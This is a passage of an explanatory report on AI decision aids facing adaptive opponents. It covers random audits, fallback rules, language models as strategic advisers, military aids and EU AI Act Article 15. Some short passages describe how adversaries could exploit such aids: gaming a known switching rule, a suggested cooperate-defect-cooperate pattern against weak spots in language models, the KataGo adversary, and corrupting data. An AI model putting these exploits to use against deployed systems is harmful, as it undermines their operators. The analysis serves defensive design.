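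In simulated auctions with four bidders, the best equilibrium strategy was to bid 75% of what the item was worth. Agents using the test stayed close to this strategy, while agents that revised their instructions without the test drifted away. A search for better replies found an average possible gain of 0.010 for agents with the test and 0.049 for those without it. The test's advantage was smaller in a simulated market where firms chose how much to produce. Stored opponents can reveal only weaknesses that past opponents exploited, so the test can complement newly trained opponents but not replace them.

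### Keep a small share of checks random

If an organisation checks only the cases its aid recommends, its new records contain nothing about the rest. A few random checks among those other cases can show what the aid is missing.

Suppose a customs service receives 1,000 parcels a day and can open 100. It opens the 100 that its AI aid ranks most suspicious and finds contraband in 40 of them. Of the 900 unopened parcels, 9 contain contraband. Then daily finds drop from 40 to 13. Smugglers may have given up, or they may have learned to make their parcels look ordinary.

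| | Before | Smugglers give up | Smugglers adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband among the top 100 | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Contraband among the other 900 | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| Daily finds from opening the top 100 | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Average finds in 30 days from 10 random checks a day among the rest | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The last two columns look identical without random checks. The service could run random checks and investigate whenever they produce at least 7 finds in 30 days. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months in which nothing had changed, and would catch the smugglers' adaptation about 95% of the time.

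To make room for 10 random checks a day, officers skip the 10 least suspicious of the top 100 parcels. If 2 of those contain contraband, the service loses 2 finds a day and gains an average of 0.1 from the random checks. The net loss is 1.9 finds a day, or about 5% of the original 40. Opening 5 random parcels a day instead of 10 would roughly halve the loss, but the service would need about twice as long to collect the same evidence.

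The service can also use the random checks for retraining, provided it gives them the right weight. Each check represents 90 of the 900 parcels, so a single find suggests about 90 parcels with contraband. This estimate is very imprecise for one day but becomes useful over a month. Officers shouldn't know which parcels the program picked at random, because they might search those less carefully.

A bank has the opposite problem, because it learns too little about the payments it blocks. In the earlier example of a suspicious website, the bank blocked 95 payments a day, 59 of them fraudulent. If it let through a random 1% of the blocked payments and the average payment were £100, it would lose about £59 a day to fraud. After 100 days it would have about 95 payments with known outcomes, enough to estimate that 62% of blocked payments were fraudulent, give or take 10 percentage points. It could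 then estimate how many honest customers it was turning away.

Random checks show only what opponents are doing under the present policy. To learn how they would respond to a different one, an organisation has to vary the policy, as the defenders studied by Blum and colleagues do.

This requirement has less direct evidence than the others. The case for it comes from gaps in poaching and fraud records, and none of the trials described here tested whether random checks improve a decision aid.

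### Set a fallback and a rule for using it

An organisation that exploits opponents' habits needs a safer policy to switch to when those habits change. It should decide in advance what will trigger the switch, because staff under pressure may explain away the first bad results.

The two-road patrol could use "always A" and switch to the mixed strategy if cargo gets through several nights in a row. But even if the smuggler hasn't adapted, cargo gets through on 20% of nights, so such a run will sometimes happen by chance.

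| Nights in a row before switching | Average time until a false alarm | Extra loss before switching, if the smuggler moves to road B for good |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 nights | 0.5 |
| 3 | 155 nights | 0.75 |
| 4 | 780 nights | 1 |

The extra loss is 0.25 a night, the difference between losing 1 and the mixed strategy's 0.75. After a false alarm, the patrol loses an extra 0.55 (0.75 instead of 0.2) each night it uses the mixed strategy unnecessarily.

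A smuggler who knows the rule could try to avoid triggering it. If the patrol switches after three bad nights, the smuggler can take road B twice, sacrifice a cargo on road A, and start again. The defender then loses an average of 0.67 a night, less than the fallback's 0.75. If the rule required five bad nights, the smuggler could take road B four times before sacrificing a cargo, and the defender would lose 0.8 a night, more than with the fallback. Requiring more evidence before switching can therefore let an opponent who knows the rule do more damage.

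All this assumes that the patrol hears about each cargo the next morning. If reports took 120 days to arrive, as they can with fraud, the extra loss under the three-night rule would rise from 0.75 to about 31. An organisation with slow feedback should rely less on opponents' habits from the start.

Deciding when to switch back is harder. Under the mixed strategy, both roads are equally good for the smuggler, so the patrol learns little from the smuggler's choices about how they would respond to "always A". The patrol could risk only what it has already gained from opponents' mistakes, as in safe exploitation in poker, or it could try "always A" again at intervals and accept a small loss each time. With the three-night rule and a new attempt every 30 nights, the patrol would lose an extra 0.75 per attempt, or 0.025 a night, to a smuggler who was waiting for it.

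### Language models as strategic advisers

Organisations increasingly ask language models for advice on negotiation and policy, where other people react to what the organisation does. A good adviser has to notice what the other side does, estimate its strategy accurately and recommend a good response. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that language models can fail at each of these steps separately.

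The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, models whose internal workings can be inspected. In one set of games, the model and an opponent repeatedly chose between two actions, and the opponent chose each action with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a simple formula to read the model's estimate of those probabilities from its internal activity. They compared this estimate with the one the model gave when asked, and with the actions it chose.

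| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| Forming an estimate | The internal estimate was more accurate than the stated one in four of five tasks |
| Updating it | By round 10, updates matched the laws of probability less than half as well as at the start |
| Acting on it | The best response to the internal estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games |

Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Playing the best response to its internal estimate would have gained 96% of the remaining improvement. Putting the estimate into the prompt changed the models' actions but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. The models also tended to favour particular action letters.

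The opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from the model's internal activity, and the moves in between were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could exploit this by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again before the end, but they didn't test such an adversary. The models struggled even though the opponents in these repeated games never adapted.

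All three models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so these percentages may not apply to newer systems. Separating the steps is still a useful design principle. A language model could estimate what an opponent is likely to do, an ordinary program could compute the response, and a random-number generator could make any random choices. Testers could then check each part separately. A convincing explanation of the opponent's strategy doesn't show that the recommended action follows from it.

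### Military decision aids

Military planners face opponents with strong reasons to adapt and deceive. The main argument for giving planners AI is speed. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, a 2025 article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that superiority in AI will help a force act effectively before its adversary does. Speed can also limit adaptation, because an opponent may not have time to work out a policy that is used for only a few days. However, the article lists overreliance and predictable results among the problems planners have yet to solve.

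Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that good data and human judgment become more valuable as prediction gets easier, and that both may be scarce in war. They expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organisations and constant controversy, and to make people more important in war. In the subtitle of their earlier report, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they call human judgment both an organisational strength and a strategic liability. If a decision aid depends on data and on people to interpret them, an enemy can attack it by corrupting the data or misleading the people.

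CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a 2025 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A program can forecast where a shell will land from well-tested equations. It has no accurate model of what an enemy will do and few direct observations, and deception may have distorted the data. CSET concludes that some of this uncertainty will always remain. It recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which staff may use an aid, recertify units regularly, and record the system's flaws and users' mistakes.

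These arguments are compatible because they apply to different tasks. An aid that plans fuel deliveries or combines reports quickly can be valuable even if it can't predict the enemy. The case is weakest for an aid that recommends a plan because similar plans worked in past wars or exercises. The enemy in an exercise may behave quite differently from a real one, and a real enemy who obtained a copy of the aid could practise against it, as the Go adversary did against KataGo.

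Oversight of AI decision aids lags behind their use. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* warns that forces are adopting battlefield systems faster than they can develop doctrine and training for them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* notes that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover aids that generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. Policymakers have given these aids less attention because they assume a human still decides. But human review offers little protection if commanders nearly always accept the advice, because an enemy who can predict the advice can then predict their decisions.

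### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes parts of these requirements legally binding for systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from interaction with people.

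| Requirement | What Article 15 asks |
|---|---|
| State what opponents can observe | Nothing specific |
| Recommend probabilities | Nothing specific |
| Test against new opponents | Where appropriate, measures against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes; no particular test or budget |
| Keep some checks random | Systems that keep learning in use must limit feedback loops; no particular method |
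| Set a fallback | Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve robustness |

The rule on feedback loops concerns biased outputs that influence a system's later inputs. A bank's fraud records have this problem if they contain only the payments the bank let through. But the rule applies to systems that "continue to learn" in use, and it is less clear whether it covers a model that an organisation replaces every six months with one trained on newer records.

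It is also unclear whether Article 15 covers an opponent who changes tactics. A fraudster who designs a payment to fool the model supplies an input meant to cause a mistake, but a smuggler who takes the unguarded road has not tampered with anything. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions, but interpret the provisions as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, a provider might have to plan for the smuggler too. Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't explicitly require them to report the worst result against an adapting opponent.

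Many of the systems described here fall outside these duties. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but exempts financial fraud detection.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use on those dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
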